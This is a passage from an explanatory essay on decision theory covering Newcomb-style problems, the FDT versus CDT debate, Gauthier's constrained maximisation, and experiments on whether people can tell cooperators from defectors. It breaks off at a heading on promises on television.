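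It is harder to say what d is. A statistical forecast can depend on the chooser's procedure if the people in the data used the same one. For example, a predictor might know that followers of FDT take one box and that the chooser is one of them. The earlier followers' choices were outputs of the procedure she is now using, so FDT should presumably treat the forecast as depending on that procedure. But most people in a sample reason only partly as she does, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for measuring the similarity.

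Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), traces the gap to the first step of the calculation. A procedure that outputs "one box" does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so this supposition implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how to reason from such suppositions is the main open problem for their theory. Schwarz wonders why the agent couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

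Schwarz also objects to FDT's advice. In his example, a blackmailer who predicts people very reliably, but not perfectly, demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The victim knows that nothing like this will happen to him again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can escape ruin for a dollar. In a harsher example from MacAskill, FDT recommends that an agent take a box in which she sees a bomb rather than pay $100 to take an empty one. The predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, planted the bomb because it expected her to pay.

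Defenders answer that agents who follow this advice hardly ever end up in these situations. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that if the predictor were infallible, a victim who refuses to pay could never have received the demand. Schwarz replied that his predictors can make mistakes, so the situation is possible. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory does better in a given situation, however the agent got there. CDT usually does better by that test. The two sides disagree largely about which test to use, so neither can settle the dispute by appealing to its own.

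Schwarz thinks FDT fails even on average in his last example, Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up miserable, though nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. A CDT agent in his position would choose not to have children and would live a better life.

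FDT counts the choices of everyone who shares the agent's procedure. That seemed to answer MacAskill's objection, but it also produces this result. FDT is therefore most convincing when the predictor has modelled this particular agent, and least convincing when the agent's choice is connected to the prediction through other people who happened to reason the same way.

### Leaving the choice to chance

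Nozick stipulates that the opaque box stays empty for anyone who randomises. Without this rule, a person could earn more by randomising than by committing to one box. Suppose the predictor can detect how likely each person is to take one box, and puts the million in the opaque box whenever that probability is above one half. Someone who takes one box with probability 0.51 always gets the million, and also collects the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases. She averages $1,000,490, $490 more than a committed one-boxer gets, although the predictor is right about her only 51% of the time.

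Neal sees no reason for the rule against randomising, since people randomise in many games, and a ban on using logarithms while deliberating would be just as strange. The rule is also hard to apply. A chooser could decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. Until she does the sum, the result is as good as random to her, but a predictor that knows the number and foresees her method can work it out.

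Aaronson closes the loophole without a ban, by having the predictor fill the box with the same probability p with which the chooser takes only that box. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, adds up the four possible outcomes:

1,000,000p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The chooser who sets p at 0.51 now averages $510,490, and the total is highest when p is 1. A causal theorist will object to letting the chance of a full box vary with p, since the predictor has already acted. If that chance is some fixed number f, the expected payoff is

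1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.

In Aaronson's version, the forecast matches the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% if p is 0.9 and 50% for a fair coin.

Neal found one case in which randomising earns more than always making the same choice. The predictor runs three simulations of the chooser and follows the majority. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the forecast, so the chooser can take both very occasionally with little risk of losing the million. The best probability of taking one box is about 0.99983, which earns an average of eight cents more than the million.

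### When each option looks worse once chosen

Some predictors can make CDT's advice change as the agent makes up her mind. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. If the traveller decides on Aleppo, she should think that Death will probably be there, so CDT recommends Damascus. If she switches to Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo.

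Some causal theorists, including Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, think she should keep revising her beliefs until neither city looks better. Here that happens when she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either. She can then go to either city, and by her own estimate she has a 50% chance of surviving.

In 2014 Ahmed added a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to let a coin that Death can't predict choose the city. Travellers who buy the toss survive half the time, while those who decide for themselves survive one time in ten. But a traveller who has come to think Death is equally likely to be in either city already gives herself a 50% chance of surviving whichever she chooses, so CDT advises her not to pay. Ahmed regards this as a decisive counterexample. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't agree that CDT gets the case wrong. They hold that Death is already in one of the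 cities and that, on the traveller's evidence, a coin is no more likely to avoid him than her own choice is.

A seller can profit from a buyer who follows causal decision theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take.

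Let the seller be right 75% of the time, whichever box the buyer takes. The box the buyer takes then contains $3 only when the seller was wrong, so the average result for the buyer is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The seller profits if she is right more than two thirds of the time. EDT recommends buying nothing, since buying a box is evidence that it is empty.

A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. The seller predicted that she would buy at most one box, so at least one of the two contains $3. The probabilities she assigns to each box being full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. She estimates that this box is worth at least $1.50, and it costs $1, so she buys it, even though she knows that buyers lose 25 cents on average.

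Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes a second version, in which the buyer can first pay $0.20 to avoid the offer altogether. A CDT agent who foresees that she will buy a box expects to lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20. That is a certain loss, and she could have lost nothing by refusing to pay and then buying neither box.

A causal decision theorist could reply that the buyer should choose a box by tossing a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, the chosen box is full at least half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents or more on average. But the seller could adopt Nozick's rule and leave both boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise.

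A causal theorist might also amend the theory so that it recommends only acts the agent would still favour after deciding on them. No act passes this test here. Once she has decided to buy the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If she decides to buy neither, both boxes are probably full, so she should buy one.

One can also accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality. Anyone who plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who can foresee her moves will lose, however well she reasons. On this view, paying the 20 cents is sensible too, because it protects the agent against a later choice that she expects to make but can't now control. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the buyer is free not to play. CDT recommends buying even though she knows the average result. Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case in which CDT advises turning down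 a free $1,000, which leaves the agent poorer and no better off in any other way.

These examples are stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem is, because the agent who loses can't blame her loss on an empty box she had no way to avoid. They don't show that EDT or FDT is right, and they require a predictor that correctly predicts this agent's choice about this purchase more than two thirds of the time.

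### Whether a predicted choice is still a choice

Some people refuse to say how many boxes they would take, because they think someone whose act is predictable has no choice to make. When Aaronson let his students vote for more than one answer, nine voted for one box, one for both boxes, and nine for the answer that the question is meaningless. He agreed with both groups of nine. He also said he would accept that he lacked free will if somebody showed him a card, after he had chosen, that correctly predicted his choice.

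Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the chooser should do if her earlier character already determines what she will do, although he was less strict about cases where the connection between character and choice is loose. Pollock held that taking both boxes would be right for anyone who really had a choice. He argued that if the predictor relies on a property that determines even a careful thinker's decision, her choice only seems voluntary. Neal replies that whether her choice is voluntary can't depend on whether a predictor uses that property. If the property makes her act involuntary, it would do so even if nobody had offered her the boxes.

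Wolfgang Spohn instead held that the chooser has in effect decided before the predictor acts, and that her later deliberation only reveals an opinion she already had. Neal objects that people sometimes reconsider and reach a different conclusion. A good predictor might foresee this change of mind, but it would still happen during the deliberation and because of it.

Most compatibilists, who think freedom can coexist with determinism, would say that a choice is free if it results from the person's own reasoning and she would have acted differently had her reasons been different. A correct prediction doesn't interfere with either condition. Lloyd's wife knew he would order the chile rellenos, but he ordered them because he liked them, and he could have had something else if he had wanted it.

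The compatibilist answer doesn't settle what would have been in the box if the chooser had acted differently. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), causal theorists commonly assume that a free decision makes no difference to anything outside its future, so the box would have had the same contents. But if determinism is true and the laws of nature hold, a different choice would have required a different past, perhaps one in which the predictor saw a different brain and made a different forecast. Schwarz accepts that "if you took one box, you would get a million" can be true if the past is allowed to vary with the choice, especially when the predictor is very reliable. He thinks the more natural reading keeps the past fixed, so a person who takes only an empty box gets nothing.

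## What an agent gains by being seen as trustworthy

An agent applies a decision theory at the moment of choice. By then a predictor has usually already acted, based on what kind of agent it thought it was dealing with. So dispositions are worth comparing as well as acts. A disposition is a standing tendency to act a certain way in a certain situation, such as paying a promised fare that nobody can enforce. How much does an agent gain from having that tendency if other people can partly see it?

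### The hitchhiker's sums

Let V be the value of rescue to the hitchhiker, c the fare, and R the probability that the driver reads him correctly. Dying in the desert counts as zero. A traveller disposed to pay gets a ride if the driver is right about him, and then hands over the fare:

Expected payoff of a payer = R × (V − c)

A traveller disposed not to pay gets a ride only if the driver is wrong, and keeps his money:

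Expected payoff of a non-payer = (1 − R) × V

The payer does better when

R > V/(2V − c)

With V at $1,000,000 and c at $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a payer can expect $989,010 and a non-payer $10,000. The threshold is lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because a one-boxer always gives up $1,000, while the hitchhiker pays only if he is rescued.

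The driver has to be a much better judge if she charges more:

| Fare | Accuracy above which paying is the better disposition |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.025% |
| $100,000 | 52.6% |
| $500,000 | 66.7% |
| $900,000 | 90.9% |
| $990,000 | 99.0% |

When the fare is nearly as large as the value of the rescue, a traveller who honestly pays it gains little from the ride, while a cheat who fools the driver gains a million. Honesty is then the better policy only if the driver is nearly infallible.

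The driver doesn't have to be equally good at reading both types. If she picks up a share a of payers and a share b of non-payers, paying is better when a/b exceeds V/(V − c), which is 1.001 with the usual figures. Suppose a timid driver picks up only 20% of payers and 1% of non-payers. She leaves most payers to die, but a payer can still expect $199,800 and a non-payer only $10,000. If a driver stops for everyone, a/b is 1 and not paying is better.

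### Gauthier's transparent agents

The hitchhiker's driver can't cheat him, because she moves first. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) considers dealings in which both sides can cheat. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) recounts that Gauthier began with the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking an agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that no group would knowingly admit such a man, so he could prosper only through other people's mistakes.

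Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the highest payoff to itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it believes are similarly disposed, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes Gauthier's condition that a constrained maximiser must expect more from cooperating, given its estimate of what the others will do, than it would get if nobody cooperated. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A constrained maximiser therefore cooperates only if the other player is more than 50% likely to do so.

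Suppose first that everyone is transparent, so that others can see each person's disposition with certainty. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other, cooperate, and get $2 each. A straightforward maximiser gets $1 from everyone, since nobody will cooperate with him. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, but Gauthier argues that this doesn't justify straightforward maximisation, because the other player's behaviour depends on the disposition he sees. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, points out that each of the straightforward maximiser's acts is the best one open to him, yet he ends up poorer than people who sometimes choose a worse one.

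Each constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects the other to, which seems to leave each waiting for the other. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, reads Gauthier as having each ask what the two of them would have agreed to do, rather than what she should do given what the other will do. She then does her part, provided she is assured that the other will do hers.

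Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects that Gauthier holds everybody else's disposition fixed while one person chooses. She can't calculate this way if other people's dispositions depend on hers. Sobel also rejects Gauthier's claim that cooperation collapses unless the cooperators exclude straightforward maximisers. In his example with three people, one always defects, but the other two still get 3 each by cooperating, compared with 2 if everyone defects. If one of these two also defected, the last cooperator would expect only 1 and would stop cooperating, leaving the new defector with 2. So both of them gain from constraint even though they can't keep the third from benefiting.

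### Translucent agents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but we predict each other well enough to count as at least translucent. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public.

For translucent agents, Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation pays u″ and mutual defection pays u′. He then needs three probabilities:

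- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will be taken in.
- s is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everybody can count on u′, the payoff when neither side trusts the other. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward maximiser takes her in:

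Constrained = u′ + s × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − s) × q × u′

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ from each person he takes in:

Straightforward = u′ + s × q × (1 − u′)

Setting the first greater than the second and dividing by s × q × (u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − s)u′/(s(u″ − u′))

Dividing the dollar payoffs above by three gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is (1 − s)/s. If half the population is constrained, the total is 3, so successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as being taken in for constrained agents to do better. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the two types tie at an average payoff of 0.4.

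If agents are opaque, a constrained maximiser is as likely to cooperate with a cheat as with another constrained maximiser. The ratio of the second probability to the first is then 1, which is never high enough to make constraint worthwhile. If agents are transparent, she never cooperates with a cheat (q is zero), so she benefits from constraint as long as there is anyone else to cooperate with.

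Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser wrongly suspects another and defects while the other cooperates. To see how this affects the result, suppose that each person reads any other correctly with probability R, independently of how well the other reads her. With the same payoffs, cooperating costs 1/3 and gives the other player 2/3. Multiplying everything by three, constraint pays when

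s × R − (1 − s)(1 − R) > 2s(1 − R)

which simplifies to

R > (1 + s)/(1 + 2s)

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

These figures are much higher than the hitchhiker's 50.025% because a player who cooperates here gives up half of what the other player's cooperation is worth, while the hitchhiker pays only a thousandth of what he gains.

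The table also shows how hard it would be for the first few honest people in a population of cheats. At an accuracy of 80%, people do better being constrained only if more than a third of the population already is. Below that share they do better cheating, so both honesty and cheating can sustain themselves. This gives some force to Franssen's main criticism, that Gauthier's argument works only for one person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is working out which disposition to adopt, no one can take s as given.

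### When looking costs something

Honest people and cheats may also live side by side indefinitely. The economist Robert Frank explained how in 1987, and at greater length in his book *Passions within Reason* (1988). He thought that someone who would feel guilty about cheating keeps a promise even when breaking it would benefit them, and that the same feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. But telling a real sign from an imitation takes time and effort.

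Suppose two honest partners get $4 each, two cheats get $2 each, and a cheat who finds an honest partner gets $6 while the partner gets nothing. An honest person can pay $1 to check partners well enough to avoid all cheats. If she checks, she gets $4 − $1 = $3. If she picks a partner at random, and a share h of people are honest, she gets $4 × h on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when h is below 75%.

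While honest people are checking, cheats can deal only with each other and get $2. Honest people do better, so their share grows, whether by imitation or by having more children. Once it passes 75%, honest people stop checking. A cheat then averages

6h + 2(1 − h) = 4h + 2

which is $2 more than an honest person gets, and the share of cheats starts to rise. The population therefore stays close to 75% honest. If the check costs k dollars, the balance is at 1 − k/4, or 90% for a check costing 40 cents. If it costs $2 or more, honest people do no better than cheats even when they check, and honesty has no advantage.

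In this example, only detection is costly. *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (Rtischev, 2012) makes displaying one's character costly too, and lets agents avoid that cost by staying opaque. Earlier evolutionary models, beginning with Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's in 1992, had mostly assumed that people could show their preferences and see those of others at no cost. In those models, everyone ends up committed to a rule that serves them better overall than choosing the best act each time. When displaying and detecting character each have a small cost, the only stable population in which everyone is alike consists of opaque agents who choose the best act each time, and partners who expect this and don't try to detect their character.

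In the desert case, this would mean that no traveller pays and no driver stops. A single honest traveller who makes the effort to show his character gains nothing, because no driver is checking for it, and a single driver who checks finds nobody worth picking up.

Rtischev also found a mixed pattern. To illustrate it with invented costs, suppose the ride costs the driver $100 in time and fuel, reading a traveller costs her $10, and it costs a traveller $100 to show that he is honest. Let t be the share of travellers who are honest and show it. A driver who stops for everyone averages $1,000t − $100. A driver who reads each traveller first, and takes only the honest ones, averages $900t − $10. The two averages are equal when t is 90%.

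An honest traveller always gets a ride and ends up with $998,900. A cheat gets a ride, worth $1,000,000, only from drivers who don't look at his character. The two do equally well on average if 0.11% of drivers look, or about one in 900. Such a small share is enough because a cheat saves only the fare and the cost of showing his character, while risking his life.

In Rtischev's model, however, the shares keep circling these values without settling at them. When nearly all travellers are honest, drivers stop looking, so cheats multiply until looking becomes worthwhile again. Over time, the shares average out at these values.

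### Believing that others can tell

People may cooperate because they think others can read them, even if nobody can. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, consider someone who intends to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but is tempted to defect. Cooperating costs her c and gives the other player a benefit b. She thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that, if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and would then defect too. By her own estimate, she gets

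β × b − c

if she cooperates, and

(1 − α) × β × b

if she defects. Cooperating is better when α × β × b > c.

With the dollar payoffs used above, b is $2 and c is $1, so α × β has to exceed one half. A player who is 80% sure the other will cooperate would need to believe that the other would notice a change of mind at least 63% of the time. If b is ten times c, 13% would be enough. This fits experiments in which cooperation becomes more common as its benefits grow, reaching almost 80% in one where the benefit was ten times the cost.

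Most of these experiments are anonymous and take place over computers, so players can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their expectations from everyday life into the laboratory. They cite work showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Their model also explains why, in Shafir and Tversky's games, about 90% of players defected when they knew what the other player had done, but only 63% when they didn't. Once the other player has chosen, he can no longer react to any sign of guilt.

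The evidence for the model is indirect. Capraro and Halpern did not measure α, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same broad patterns. If their model is right, many people are honest partly because of a mistaken belief. An anonymous player who holds this belief pays c and gets nothing in return, although her partner benefits.

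### What a readable character can cost

A person whom everyone knows to be kind is easy to exploit. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied programs that could read each other's code, and found that one strategy did even better than constrained maximisation. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return and would defect otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the strategies, and in dollars the results are:

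| | Against someone who always cooperates | Against its own kind | Against someone who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Constrained maximiser | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | $3 | $2 | $1 |

The reciprocal cooperator takes advantage of people who would cooperate with anybody, so those people get nothing from dealing with it. Being seen as cooperative helps only if others also see that the cooperation is conditional.

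Being visibly reasonable can also hurt a person in bargaining. Rtischev imagines an island where a "pusher" and a "puller" must work together to extract something valuable, and the pusher proposes how to divide it. Say it is worth $10 and offers are in whole dollars. The pusher will offer $1 to a puller known to accept anything better than nothing, but $9 to one known to refuse anything less, because the pusher prefers $1 to nothing. If the pusher can't tell which kind he faces, the stubborn puller may be offered too little, refuse, and get nothing.

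The hitchhiker's driver can exploit his honesty in the same way, by raising the fare. If she can see that he will pay whatever he promises, and that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, she can charge almost all of it. Being trustworthy saves his life, but nearly all the gain goes to her. A less perceptive driver can't push her luck so far. Rearranging the earlier condition, paying remains the better disposition only while

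c < V × (2 − 1/R)

so if the driver is right 80% of the time, a fare above $750,000 makes it better to be a cheat.

Honesty can also attract criminals. A kidnapper who wants $1,000 that his victim isn't carrying can release the victim in return for a promise to send it, but only if the victim keeps promises. So he has a reason to kidnap honest people rather than cheats. It would take 999 such kidnappings to cancel out the gain from one rescue by a driver who reads people perfectly, and most people are about as unlikely to be kidnapped as to be stranded in a desert. An agent can avoid attracting kidnappers by keeping all promises except those made under threat, and by being known for it. But a disposition with exceptions is harder for others to read, and a driver may wonder whether a dying man's promise counts as one made under threat.

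Finally, an agent may gain more by seeming trustworthy than by being trustworthy. At an accuracy of 99% and a fare of $1,000, an honest traveller can expect $989,010. A cheat who passed for honest just as often could expect $990,000, only $990 more. If learning to fake sincerity costs more than that, or leaves him even a tenth of a percentage point less convincing, he does better to be honest. With a fare of $900,000, an honest traveller can expect only $99,000, while a cheat who fools just one driver in ten can expect $100,000. Faking honesty is therefore most tempting when keeping one's word is expensive. Gauthier's argument also gives no reason to be honest with people who can't tell an honest person from a cheat.

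### Reputation without reading character

Much everyday trust depends on people expecting to deal with each other again, rather than on reading anyone's character. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but whoever gets help first has no reason to return it. Neither trusts the other, so both lose their harvests. If they will be neighbours for years, however, each has a reason to return help, because the other can stop helping if he doesn't.

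Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual dollar payoffs at every harvest, and after each harvest there is a probability w that there will be another. Each farmer helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Helping every time is worth $2 a harvest. Cheating is worth $3 once and $1 a harvest after that. Helping is therefore better in the long run when

2/(1 − w) > 3 + w/(1 − w)

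which holds when w is above one half. Neither farmer has to be good or look good, because a straightforward maximiser would make the same calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as an explanation of why people are more courteous in villages than in cities, and leave better tips in restaurants near home.

If the driver could tell everyone in the hitchhiker's town that he had cheated her, and this would cost him more than $1,000 in later dealings, she could count on him to pay the fare without looking at his face. But if both farmers know which harvest will be their last, a farmer gains by cheating at that one, however they have treated each other before. Since each expects the other to cheat then, neither has a reason to help at the harvest before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest.

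People playing a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds usually cooperate until shortly before the end. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that this can be rational for self-interested players who think the other might be someone who returns cooperation. Even a player willing to cheat then does better by cooperating until the last few rounds, because cheating earlier would destroy that belief.

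A long record of kept promises is weak evidence of honesty if keeping them was profitable, because a patient cheat would have the same record. The driver would learn little from hearing that the hitchhiker always pays his debts to his neighbours. She would learn more from what he did when nobody could have found out, but other people are least likely to know that, so she has to rely on his face, his voice and what he says.

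## How well people recognise who will cooperate

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments both depend on honest people recognising each other more often than they would by chance. Psychologists and economists have tested this by letting people meet, having each make a choice that can help or hurt the other, and comparing each person's prediction with the other's choice. The results apply to the hitchhiker case only if participants who planned to cheat had a reason to hide it.

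A guess about another person can also be right without any insight into that person. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had people play one of four games that differed only in how much mutual cooperation paid. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased, and players' expectations of cooperation closely followed the increase. The players had judged the temptation to defect correctly, but this skill gives honest people no advantage, because an honest person and a cheat face the same temptation in the same game.

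### Half an hour with two strangers

Frank published the best-known test in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Ninety-nine students met in groups of three strangers. They learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with the dollar payoffs used in the last section, then talked for half an hour. In one version they could make unenforced promises to cooperate, and in another they could not make promises. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The experimenters never told the students what their partners had chosen.

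The students cooperated in 73.7% of their choices. When they predicted that someone would cooperate they were right 80.7% of the time, and when they predicted defection they were right 56.8% of the time. With 198 predictions, those percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted defection | 16 | 21 |

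The students were right 76.3% of the time, hardly better than the 73.7% they would have scored by always predicting cooperation. But they expected cooperation more often from partners who cooperated (89%) than from partners who defected (60%). This difference of 29 percentage points is the same quantity as R1 + R2 − 1 in Newcomb's problem, where, with the usual payoffs, one-boxers earn more on average once it exceeds a tenth of a percentage point. The students were weak at recognising defectors, most of whom they expected to cooperate.

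### Repeating the experiment

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar experiments and combines them with Frank's and two others, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and Lawrence Reed and colleagues (2012). In all six, students knew about the game while they talked.

The researchers measured accuracy by the odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts that a cooperator will cooperate, divided by the odds that she predicts that a defector will cooperate. A ratio of 1 means her predictions carry no information.

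| | People | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | Threes or fours, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | Threes, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | Pairs or threes, 10–20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| All six experiments | 702 | 1,368 | | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

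If a player expects cooperation from 60% of defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 means she expects it from 77% of cooperators. The counts in Frank's experiment give a ratio of about 5.5, so his students did much better than the average of the six.

The results varied more than chance would explain, and the reasons are unclear. The experiment that failed had the largest groups, which fits Frank's suggestion that people learn less about each other in larger groups. Study 3, the most successful of Sparks's three, was the only one of the six experiments in which players found out afterwards what their partners had chosen. Excluding Study 3 lowers the combined ratio slightly, to 1.99.

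All these figures exclude people who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have made the predictions look more accurate without showing that people can detect pretence.

Some of the students already knew each other. In Brosig's study, these acquaintances predicted each other perfectly, but there were very few of them. In Sparks's first study, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. Knowing someone's past may help a great deal, but these experiments hardly test whether it does.

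### When nobody expects a game

When people know a game is coming, their conversation is unusual because they can discuss how they will play. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) therefore kept the game secret until 105 students had chatted in threes for ten minutes. They then gave each student $3 per partner to keep or transfer to that partner. They doubled any money transferred, making the payoffs exactly three times those in Frank's experiment.

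The students cooperated in 66% of their choices. They then guessed what their partners had done towards them and were right 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108.1. Always guessing cooperation would have made them right 136 times. Yet over 90% of the students treated both partners alike, so most of them apparently had a settled inclination that the others couldn't see.

People who watched the conversations on video did little better than chance. Viewers who learned about the game only afterwards made 228 correct guesses out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance, and viewers who knew about it beforehand made 213 out of 411, against 206.6. The first group's small advantage came entirely from guesses about people of the opposite sex. The researchers hadn't predicted that pattern, so it may well be an accident.

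David DeSteno and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2012. They also surprised people with a game after a conversation, and found that those who had talked face to face predicted each other's behaviour better than those who had only exchanged messages online. They reported four gestures that predicted that a person would share less: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's instructions to record these gestures and found no connection with defection or with people's guesses about who would defect.

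The simplest explanation for the contrast with Frank's students is that Manson's students hadn't heard of the game when they talked, so they had no occasion to say anything relevant. Those who would later defect had no guilt to hide and no lies to tell about it. Their partners could detect only a general lack of kindness, which ten minutes of small talk may not reveal.

### What a promise adds

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separated the effect of promises from the effect of meeting and talking. In the experiment, 334 people in Amsterdam played one prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. These payoffs are four times those in Frank's game.

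One group chose before meeting their partners. A second group sat facing their partners in silence for ten seconds before choosing. The third talked for two minutes but could not say anything that their later choice could turn into a lie, so they could discuss fairness but not promise to cooperate. The fourth talked for two minutes without restrictions. Everyone estimated the chance that their partner would cooperate.

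The rules were hard to enforce. Eight pairs in the silent group made signs to each other, 13 pairs in the third group made promises anyway, and three pairs swapped identity cards as a guarantee. The researchers left all of these out, along with a few other pairs, and analysed the remaining 276 people. The average earnings below follow from how many pairs made each combination of choices:

| Contact before choosing | Cooperated | Extra trust in those who cooperated | Average earnings of cooperators | Average earnings of defectors |
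|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6 points | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Silent meeting | 24% | 2 points | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 16 points | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Unrestricted talk | 77% | 37 points | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The third column shows how much higher people's estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected. The first two figures could easily be due to chance, and the third is borderline. Only unrestricted talk clearly made people good at predicting their partners.

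Free talk also removed nearly all the profit from defecting. A defector earned over four times as much as a cooperator when the players chose before meeting, but only about 4% more after they had talked freely. The gap shrank because, after free talk, 50 of the 57 cooperators had a partner who also cooperated, compared with two of the 12 who chose before meeting. The 4% difference rests on only 17 defectors, and if one of the cooperators they exploited had defected instead, cooperators would have earned more than defectors.

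Much of the improvement seems to come from the promises themselves. Of the 61 people who promised to cooperate, 54 did so, while only three of the 13 who made no promise cooperated. A listener who trusted everyone who promised and nobody else would therefore have been right about 64 of the 74 people (86%), even without seeing their faces.

He et al. attribute 74% of the rise in cooperation to people recognising what kind of partner they had, and the other 26% to promises that bound their makers. But they count believing a partner's promise as recognising the partner's type. The 74% therefore includes listening to words as well as reading character, and the weaker results from the group without promises suggest that people recognised types mainly from the words.

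Promises might also reveal who is honest without making anyone more honest. Ismayilov and Potters tested this in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*. In their game, people who had written a promise behaved more trustworthily even when the experimenters never delivered it. People in another group, who could send messages but not promises, were on average no less trustworthy. The promises had apparently shown who was trustworthy without changing how people behaved. The jump from 43% to 77% in Amsterdam suggests that promises did change behaviour there, though perhaps only because each player now expected the other to cooperate.

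Promises help distinguish cooperators from defectors only while some defectors are unwilling to make them. The ten silent defectors in Amsterdam could have promised too. Liars could also learn to imitate messages that people believe. In *Promises and lies* (Chen and Houser, 2016), for example, observers put more trust in longer handwritten messages, and a liar can easily write a longer message.

### Promises on television

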